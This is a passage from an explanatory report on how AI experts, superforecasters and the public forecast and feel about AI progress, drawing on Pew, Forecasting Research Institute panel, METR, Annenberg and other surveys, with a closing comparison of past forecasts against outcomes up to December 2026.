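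Part of the gap comes from the gender balance of the experts surveyed. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the experts must have been men. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would have given about 50%, which would cut the gap with the public from 39 points to roughly 33. The difference by employer was smaller, with 63% of experts in private business and 55% of those at universities expecting a positive effect.

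Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly review of the field, reuses Pew's data, so a 2026 headline about a growing gap between experts and the public may rest on answers from 2024. A single survey cannot show that a gap is growing. Pew's earlier surveys show the American public becoming more concerned since 2021, but Pew would have to survey experts again to learn whether, and by how much, their views had changed too.

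### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to measure change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, called waves, which drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions with written rules for deciding the answers later, and panelists can win prizes for accuracy.

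The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, so more than half came from groups whose main work is not building AI. The four groups gave similar forecasts, so including economists and policy specialists probably did little to distort the comparison with the public. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between the groups and found significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. With only about 70 people in most groups, the tests could have missed moderate differences.

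Participants also differed from the people invited. About 28% of participants had some tie to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of participants and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups and less to the others, and their main results barely changed.

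The public sample needs the most careful interpretation because most of its members had already completed demanding projects for the institute, some lasting several weeks, on an online platform that pays people to do research tasks. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each wave, about twice as long as Pew aims for in its own surveys, and was paid $8 for it. The median expert spent 44 minutes and was paid about $167. The institute weighted the public's answers to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education and party. Weighting cannot correct for other differences, such as patience or an interest in forecasting.

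Careful respondents are less likely to guess at random. Murphy and colleagues also checked whether poor understanding explained the public's forecasts by comparing people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress from AI than the other.

In the first three waves, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and for more in 21%. The rest showed no significant difference. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by then, and the public expected 12%.

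### The disputed scenario question

One question in the first wave drew criticism that also matters for interpreting the panel's other results. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels and outperform any human software engineer. The white paper first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and that figure spread.

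The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened, not how likely they thought rapid progress was. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why the difference matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose that a panelist, Carla, gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and, because some people are easily impressed, 20% to choose it if it does not. Her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%. A reader who took 34% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 14 points. Carla would also have had to do this calculation after reading three and a half pages of scenarios.

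At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had answered the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too. Since some answers were about the panel and some about the world, it is unclear exactly what the 23% measures. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that forecasters can be scored only on something people can later count, such as votes, and not on "rapid progress" itself. It also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the white paper's five main findings. titotal accepted that last point, but suggested also asking experts directly how likely they thought rapid progress was, even if nobody could score the answer.

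A commenter on the post objected to the choices offered. Even in the slow world, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, though slowly and with occasional help. Someone who expected less had no option to pick, and reading about such a world may have raised people's sense of what was normal. This criticism applies to both experts and the public, so it weakens the absolute figures more than the gap between the groups.

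### The wave of April and May 2026

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included general questions about AI's future. These are its main results for the three groups:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale (average) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
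| Longest software task AI will do with 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The impact question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability across the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. The gap of 0.81 levels between experts and the public is most of the distance between credit cards and electricity. The scale measures only the size of the change, so a technology could reach level 9 by doing enormous harm.

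The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took part both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' answers had risen by 0.20, superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07. The gap between experts and the public, which had been 0.68, grew by about a fifth in nine months. This is better evidence of a growing gap than Pew's survey, though it measures how much people expect AI to matter, not whether they like it.

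The software question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This length is the model's 80% time horizon. A model with a three-hour horizon has an 80% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person three hours, though the model may need only minutes. The measure covers software tasks whose results can be checked, so it is a poor guide to when AI could replace a nurse or a teacher.

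When the survey wave opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. All three groups expected it to at least double by the end of the year, and their forecasts for December were within half an hour of each other. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The groups differed more on when the horizon would reach eight hours, which is about 1.4 doublings from three hours. The public's median date of 2037 implies around seven years per doubling, although the public expected the doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours to take just over eight months. Experts also expected a slowdown, but to roughly three years per doubling.

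These sums combine medians from two questions, and possibly no one held both views. Still, the public's near and distant forecasts are hard to reconcile unless many people expected progress to stall soon. It seems more likely that the distant forecast, 2037, came less from calculation than from a general feeling that such things take a long time, much as some Americans in 2018 may have chosen a number near the middle of the scale.

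The superforecasters do not fit the outsider claim. They were chosen for the panel because they had forecast well, mostly on world politics, not because they worked on AI. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did, and they were the most hopeful of the three groups about AI's effect on the country.

The question about AI's effect on the country resembles Pew's, and similar shares of experts expected a positive effect, 57.5% in the panel and 56% in Pew's survey. Among the public, the shares were 42.0% in the panel and 17% in Pew's survey. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", which may have drawn people away from the positive answers. But even among Pew's respondents who chose a side, only a third were positive (17% out of 52%). Opinion may also have changed between 2024 and 2026. The most likely reason for the gap,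 though, is that people who do research tasks online for pay are more comfortable with technology than most Americans. If that is right, the panel understates how negative the public is about AI, and it might overstate how much progress the public expects.

The wave also included questions about how AI would change people. Experts were more hopeful than the public about problem-solving, which 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public expected AI to improve, and about making difficult decisions (58.3% and 36.9%). Similar shares, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public, expected people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's survey, however, experts were much less concerned than the public about a loss of human connection. The surveys' different samples and dates may explain this, but experts could also agree with the public that relationships will suffer and consider it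 less important.

### Harm and benefit

The public gave lower odds of an AI disaster than experts or superforecasters did. In the ninth wave of its survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

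In Pew's survey, the public had been more likely than experts to say that AI would cause major harm to humans. This can be consistent with the panel's result because "major harm" could mean millions of lost jobs or widespread loneliness among teenagers, while the panel's question required a specific event of a specific size. Experts who expect AI to run power grids and hospitals by 2050 have more reason to expect a serious failure in one of them at some point than members of the public who expect AI to matter less. The superforecasters gave the highest odds of a disaster and were also the most hopeful about the next 20 years, just as people can expect car or plane crashes and still think the technology is good overall.

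The same wave tested whether the speed of progress changes how dangerous experts think AI is. The question concerned a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both hopeful and gloomy forecasters explained that fast progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. This is the strongest support so far for a link between expecting rapid progress soon and fearing AI. If experts on this panel became convinced that rapid progress was near, their estimates of the danger would rise about fivefold. But the link cannot explain the difference between experts and the public in these surveys, because the public expects slower progress but has a more negative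 view of AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. On policy, experts strongly preferred targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

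The tenth wave, in June and July, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Most groups of forecasters expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat however fast AI advanced. Pew had similarly found in 2024 that only 22% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI was likely to make people happier.

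### A smaller survey, mostly European

Both projects surveyed the American public and defined "expert" broadly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) came closer to comparing practitioners with everyone else. In 2025 Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin, computer scientists at the universities of Sheffield and Manchester, surveyed 102 self-described AI academics or industry professionals and 234 members of the public. They removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below the middle of a five-point scale. After filtering, 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public remained, most of them in Europe.

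These practitioners, who researched or built AI, were much less optimistic than Pew's experts. Among them, 33% had a favourable view of AI's effect on society over the next ten years or so, and 51% had a negative one. As in the American surveys, they were still more optimistic than the public, of whom 10% were favourable and 77% negative.

Loakman and Lin recruited a convenience sample, made up of people they could easily reach, through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. People with strong feelings about AI had more reason to reply and pass on the link. The low figures for both groups may partly reflect this way of recruiting. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages because it agrees with Pew's.

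The public in this survey largely rejected the idea that AI can think and be conscious, averaging 1.44 on a scale from 1 (strongly no) to 5, while practitioners averaged 2.22. On whether AI can be creative, 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly disagreed. These results are the opposite of what Brooks's argument would predict, and they also fit poorly with Pew's finding about AI thinking on its own. Some of the difference from Pew may come from the wording, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and Loakman and Lin asked about AI today. People with a negative view of AI may also be reluctant to credit it with any abilities.

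About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between them and the rest. Being close to the technical work without doing it apparently did not make people more hopeful. Loakman and Lin also describe a 2023 survey by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, in which 122 members of the German public separately rated how likely and how bad various developments were. Cybersecurity threats were the most serious concern when the two ratings were combined. Respondents thought threats to their careers and personal lives were unlikely, and they both expected and welcomed machines that would do unpleasant work. The survey included no practitioners for comparison, and its sample was too small to represent Germany.

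### How far the reversal since 2017 is real

In Walsh's 2017 survey, the public's predicted date for human-level machines was 22 years earlier than AI researchers'. In spring 2026, the public's predicted date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than experts'. On the face of it, the public has gone from expecting faster progress than experts to expecting slower progress.

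The surveys differ too much to measure the size of the swap. Walsh asked about machines that could do most human professions, while the panel was asked only about software. His experts were AI authors and roboticists, while the panel's also include economists and policy specialists. His public respondents had just read an article about a poker program's success. The panel's had read background notes with past and current figures, such as a time horizon of 1.5 hours, which may have kept their forecasts close to those figures. Any of these differences could move a median by several years.

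The direction of these differences is more certain than their size. In the 2026 panel, experts and the public answered identical questions in the same weeks, and the public expected less on most of them. The change in public expectations since 2018 also looks too large to be an effect of question wording. In 2018, Americans gave a 50% chance that by 2026 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Such machines should be able to do a day's work in software, or something close to it, but the public in 2026 did not expect that for another eleven years.

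Both groups probably changed their expectations. AI researchers brought their forecast dates forward sharply after 2022, and members of the public who had used chatbots had learned about limits that nobody could have known in 2018. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which falls between the two extremes, researchers and the public gave the same median date for AI with subjective experience. The survey concerned a different ability, so it cannot confirm that the two groups' forecasts crossed then.

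Beliefs about subjective experience may be one reason the public gave later dates than researchers did. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of researchers did not hold this view for any of these tasks. The public also gave a higher chance that AI would never have subjective experience (a median of 25%, against 10% for researchers). People who believe that a judge must be able to feel, and doubt that a machine ever will, have good reason to expect machines to take over slowly. If this explanation is right, the public overestimates how hard it is to get machines to do such work, whereas the outsider claim is that the public underestimates it.

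In 2018 Americans expected human-level machines soon and were slightly more pessimistic about them than researchers were. By 2024 to 2026 the public was still more pessimistic than the experts, by a wider margin on most general questions, even though it now expected less from the technology. Americans' worry about AI therefore no longer rests on a belief that powerful machines will arrive sooner than experts think.

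## What worries the public in 2026, and whether knowledge or use reduces it

In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 22 and 28 June.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the months before the 2023 survey, ChatGPT became famous and leading researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising after 2023, and in 2026 a majority (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time.

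### What the wording changes

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026. He chose only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can go badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew put the same question to its random panel. These are three of the five surveys:

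| Question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July: AI's effect on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March: whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% |

In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The ratio was almost six to one in Pew's survey but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people with mixed feelings choose a middle answer if a pollster offers one, which lowers the positive share most. Ipsos found that 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

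Pew also changed its question. The 2021 version began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn tasks such as recognising speech. The share of concerned people barely moved between 2021 and 2022, so the old wording probably explains little of the rise.

The size of the partisan gap can also depend on the question asked. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

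### Four kinds of fear

Most of the fears people report in these polls are about lost jobs, people misusing AI, AI acting on its own, or companies and governments that cannot be trusted with it. Some of these fears depend much more than others on advanced AI arriving soon.

Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports that a similar share of people in Britain, seven in ten, are worried about AI's economic effects, and that one in five expect it to cause civil unrest. The survey covered 2,000 people aged 16 or over in April, according to the slides in Simperl (2026), *More fear than hope*.

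Nearly six in ten of the British respondents agreed with Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that half of junior office jobs could disappear within five years. This fear has an early date, but the date came from the head of an AI company. People can also fear job losses without expecting human-level machines, because an employer can cut staff once software does part of their work. In UC Merced's experiment, giving people earlier dates for job losses generally did not make them more concerned.

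People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% of 1,320 Americans surveyed in June and July expected AI to be bad for employment. In a February and March round, 29% worried about losing their own job or some of their hours, which is about 41% of workers once the 30% who were not working are excluded.

**Misuse by people.** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. YouGov's panellists choose to join, so Roser's warning about volunteers applies here.

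Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears also found concern about misuse. In April 2026, 51.9% of the 1,221 adults surveyed were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which ranked third after corrupt government officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) notes that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, makes the order from third to tenth place uncertain.

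The headline about a new top-ten fear also overstates the change. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025), 49.2% of respondents were already afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, almost the same share as feared for the economy a year later. By then, Chapman had changed its questions about AI, and some other fears had declined. Fear of corrupt officials, for instance, fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. AI could therefore rise in the ranking even if the share of people who feared it hardly changed.

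People already encounter misuse of AI, so their worry about it doesn't depend on forecasts. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK. Of these, 61% reported having come across false information generated by AI, and 58% reported financial fraud. Many of them could not have known for certain that AI was responsible.

**AI acting on its own.** In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% believe there is a risk. That is reasonable, though some people who are somewhat concerned may consider the risk tiny.

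*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain of it. The title describes an emotion, but the poll measured beliefs about likelihood. The answers are also hard to convert into probabilities, since one person's moderate chance may be 5% and another's 40%. They fit poorly with the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel, whose median member gave only a 35% chance of a far smaller AI disaster by 2050.

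The fear that AI could destroy humanity depends more than the others on what people expect machines to become, because no existing system could do it. People can still have this fear without expecting the danger soon, since neither question included a date and a parent may worry about 2080. Practitioners were also encouraging the fear at the time. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei had called on leading American AI companies to slow down together.

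**Distrust of companies and governments.** CBS News found that people generally don't expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People preferred slowing it down. The Politico question drew a stronger response, with 48% agreeing that AI was advanced enough that its development should be paused. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. People who distrust the warnings in this way would be less afraid of extinction.

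People do not trust governments much either. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of British adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. Americans fear corrupt officials more than anything else on Chapman's list, yet 68% of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can want regulation without much trust in the officials who would write it. They could also hold all of these views without expecting AI to improve further.

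Some worries fit none of these groups well. In Annenberg's survey, 48% expected AI to harm the environment, and opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61% in four months. An Anthropic survey, covered in The Decoder's *Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, found that 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. The more useful people find AI now, the more they fear this.

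### Whether people who use AI worry less

The deficit model attributes distrust to a lack of knowledge, and a popular variant attributes it to a lack of experience. Chapman's survey figures seem to support the variant. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news article on the survey, reports that 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

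Annenberg's results show which worries differ between users and non-users. It sorted respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost every day, and light users less often. The table gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years:

| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
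| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users about the country as a whole, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. If experience taught people that their fears were mistaken, heavy users should have been less worried about jobs and privacy too. The two groups differed more in the benefits they expected. In the spring round, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users thought AI would be good for medical research. Heavy users may therefore have a better overall opinion of AI because they see more to gain.

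The Decoder reports that daily users of AI at work were much less worried about losing their jobs. Anthropic, which ran that survey, sells AI. People whose jobs suit the technology may also be both the most likely to use it daily and the least likely to lose work to it. Annenberg found no clear pattern of this kind. Going by its spring figures, the share of workers worried about their own job or hours was about 46% among non-users, 39% among light users and 42% among heavy users.

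In Annenberg's survey, younger adults were more likely than older ones to use AI, but also more pessimistic about its effect on the country. Only 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI in the past month, compared with 34% of those aged 65 or over, yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of the older group. British university students, however, were more hopeful than the general public. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 43% of students called AI positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public.

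Worry also rose as use spread, a pattern Quinnipiac described in the title of its March 2026 release. Use could still have a calming effect. If the whole nine-point gap in Chapman's survey came from using AI, and 40% of Americans went from never using it to using it weekly between 2021 and 2026, fear would have fallen by only 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 points. Pew's measure of concern rose by 15 points over the same period, so other causes could easily have hidden a drop of that size.

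The gap between users and non-users does not show whether using AI calms people or calm people are readier to use it. David Brancaccio, discussing the Chapman survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), said he couldn't tell from the data. Annenberg could come closer to an answer because it interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, but its published tables do not compare people who started using AI between the rounds with people who did not.

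### Knowledge, awe and fear

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. Of 301 online respondents, 64% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at knowledgeable customers.

In seven studies, Tully and her co-authors mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Six of the studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, which is better than asking people to rate themselves. In one, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test, read a sample report by ChatGPT and said how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it. In another, 401 online workers reported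 how often they had used five kinds of AI tool over the previous six months. Those who knew less had used them more, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender and readiness to adopt new technology.

The explanation Tully and colleagues propose is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works:

1. A program does something that people associate with a human trait, such as judging whether a joke is funny.
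2. Someone who knows little about AI cannot see how a machine without a sense of humour could do this, so it seems like magic. Someone who knows more recognises pattern matching.
3. The magic inspires awe, and awe makes people want to use the program.

The effect should therefore disappear for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do various tasks. People who knew less about AI were more willing to choose it for tasks that seemed to need human traits, while those who knew more were more willing to choose it for the other tasks.

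The fifth study, with 1,000 online participants, is the most relevant to the outsider claim because it also measured fear. Participants rated statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans" on a seven-point scale. People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it but also more interested in using it. The fear result fits the deficit model, but the relationship was weak. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test was associated with 0.09 points less fear, and the reported statistics imply that knowledge accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear.

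The same participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including driving a car and composing a song. Those who knew less about AI rated it less capable. This counts against the mechanism in the outsider claim, that ignorance leads people to overestimate machines, which frightens them. On this evidence, Brooks is right that people who know little find human-like performance more magical, but wrong that they conclude the machine can do more.

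Tully and colleagues did not teach anybody about AI, so their results cannot show that learning changes how people feel. Some other trait might make people both less knowledgeable and more easily awed. The study comparing countries is the weakest. It used an Ipsos survey of 19,504 adults from late 2021, in which average agreement with four favourable statements about AI ranged from 37% to 80% across countries. Agreement was lower in countries with more AI expertise. But the measure of expertise counted things like AI job titles and programming activity, which are weak evidence of what an ordinary citizen knows.

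*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it than in the United States. The United States has the largest AI companies, and its public is among the most worried.

### What researchers believe the public lacks

Many AI researchers nevertheless hold the deficit model. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public". Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that researchers assume people distrust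 AI because they have low AI literacy.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, compares the researchers with the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. When the two groups chose harms from a list, however, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top. The comparison is rough, because the public's answers came from a 2023 British survey and the researchers worked in 92 countries. Like Annenberg's comparison of heavy users and non-users, it still shows wide disagreement about benefits and much less about harms.

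Researchers also share some of the public's distrust. A majority of those surveyed thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and only a quarter would let companies train their models on any publicly available text or images. Ignorance of AI cannot explain these views, since 75% of the respondents worked mostly on AI. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. Technical knowledge is unlikely to explain that difference, and a stake in the industry is a more plausible reason.

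O'Donovan's team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, and misuse second, with 9.9%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, fewer than the 5.4% who named public misunderstanding of AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the survey, team member Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". But each person could name only one worry, so the results don't show that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud. In Grace and colleagues' survey a year earlier, 38% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

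Another 3% of answers were about people trusting AI blindly or using it carelessly. One researcher wrote of "blind use of AI, without understanding of its limitations", which is close to what alarmed Weizenbaum. Tully and colleagues' results suggest this worry is sensible, since the people who know least about AI are often the keenest to use it.

### Whether teaching people would help

Calls to educate the public about AI remain common. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, recommends literacy programmes for groups that are more sceptical of AI or less familiar with it. Loakman and Lin want the public to be better informed, but they also want practitioners to listen more to people outside the industry. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp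 the potential for innovation".

Some fears rest on bad information. Communications of the ACM describes British focus groups whose assumptions about military AI came largely from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media. In a Texas study, people who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots than AI taking jobs.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed the public about eight specific uses of AI in October and November 2024, and people's answers varied with the use. Respondents thought the benefits of using AI to assess cancer risk outweighed the concerns, but 64% worried that doctors would rely on the technology instead of their own judgment. Driverless cars were the least popular use, yet 63% saw better access to transport as a major benefit. Modhvadia concludes that people have nuanced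 views that don't depend on technical detail. The survey did not test technical knowledge, so it cannot show whether such knowledge would change people's views.

Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the public, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, who were particularly worried about false accusations. Researchers had already found that some facial-recognition programs classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. People in these groups have more reason to be concerned, and learning how the software works could well confirm their fears.

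Learning that a system exists can cause concern too. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare benefits. After being told about it, 59% were concerned, up from 44% two years earlier.

Workshops run by Nesta, a British innovation charity, on an AI tool for social workers are the closest thing to a test of whether teaching people about AI reduces their worry. TechRound reports that 74% of participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks after discussing and trying the tool, and that support rose as they learned how it worked and how people reviewed its output. Before the workshops, 13% were satisfied with the existing social care process, but that figure doesn't measure support for the tool. There is no sign of a comparison group, and participants learned about the human checks as well as the software. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 72% said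 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of a procedure for appealing against its decisions.

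## Forecasts compared with what AI had done by December 2026

By December 2026, enough had happened to check the forecasts that practitioners, superforecasters and the public had made for specific dates, and to see which groups had misjudged how hard AI is.

A single forecast is hard to mark right or wrong, because someone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2026 has not necessarily made a mistake if it does not happen. Forecasters use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast for something that does not happen scores 0.01, a 20% forecast for something that does happen scores 0.64, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. One score can be luck, so it is more useful to look at whether a group's forecasts were mostly too high or mostly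 too low.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI wins at top-level poker in about 2020 | 2019 | About right |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about 2022 | Not by then | Too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes a high-school essay that earns high marks in 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
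| AI researchers, 2016 | AI matches the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest in about 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same, in 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2050 | September 2026 | 24 years too late |
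| US public, 2018 | Even odds that machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by 2026 | Not by December 2026 | Too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals employ more radiologists | Too early |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Not by then | Too early |

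### Essays, contests and laundry

In 2016, researchers estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible for AI, with 24 to 52 people judging each one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives about 8 years for writing simple Python programs and about 10 for a high-school history essay. It gives 34 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition for university students, and 43 for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish.

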